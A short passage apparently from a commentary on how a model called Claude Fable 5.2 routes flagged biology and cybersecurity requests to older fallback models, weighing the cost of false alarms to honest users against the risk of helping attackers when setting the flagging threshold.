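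The fallback models have changed less than the main model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5.5 is now available. A newer Opus model would be more useful to honest programmers, but it might also help attackers more. As Fable improves and the fallbacks stay the same, honest users lose more from each false alarm, which is a reason to raise the threshold for flagging requests. But Fable could also do more harm by answering a dangerous request, which is a reason to lower the threshold.
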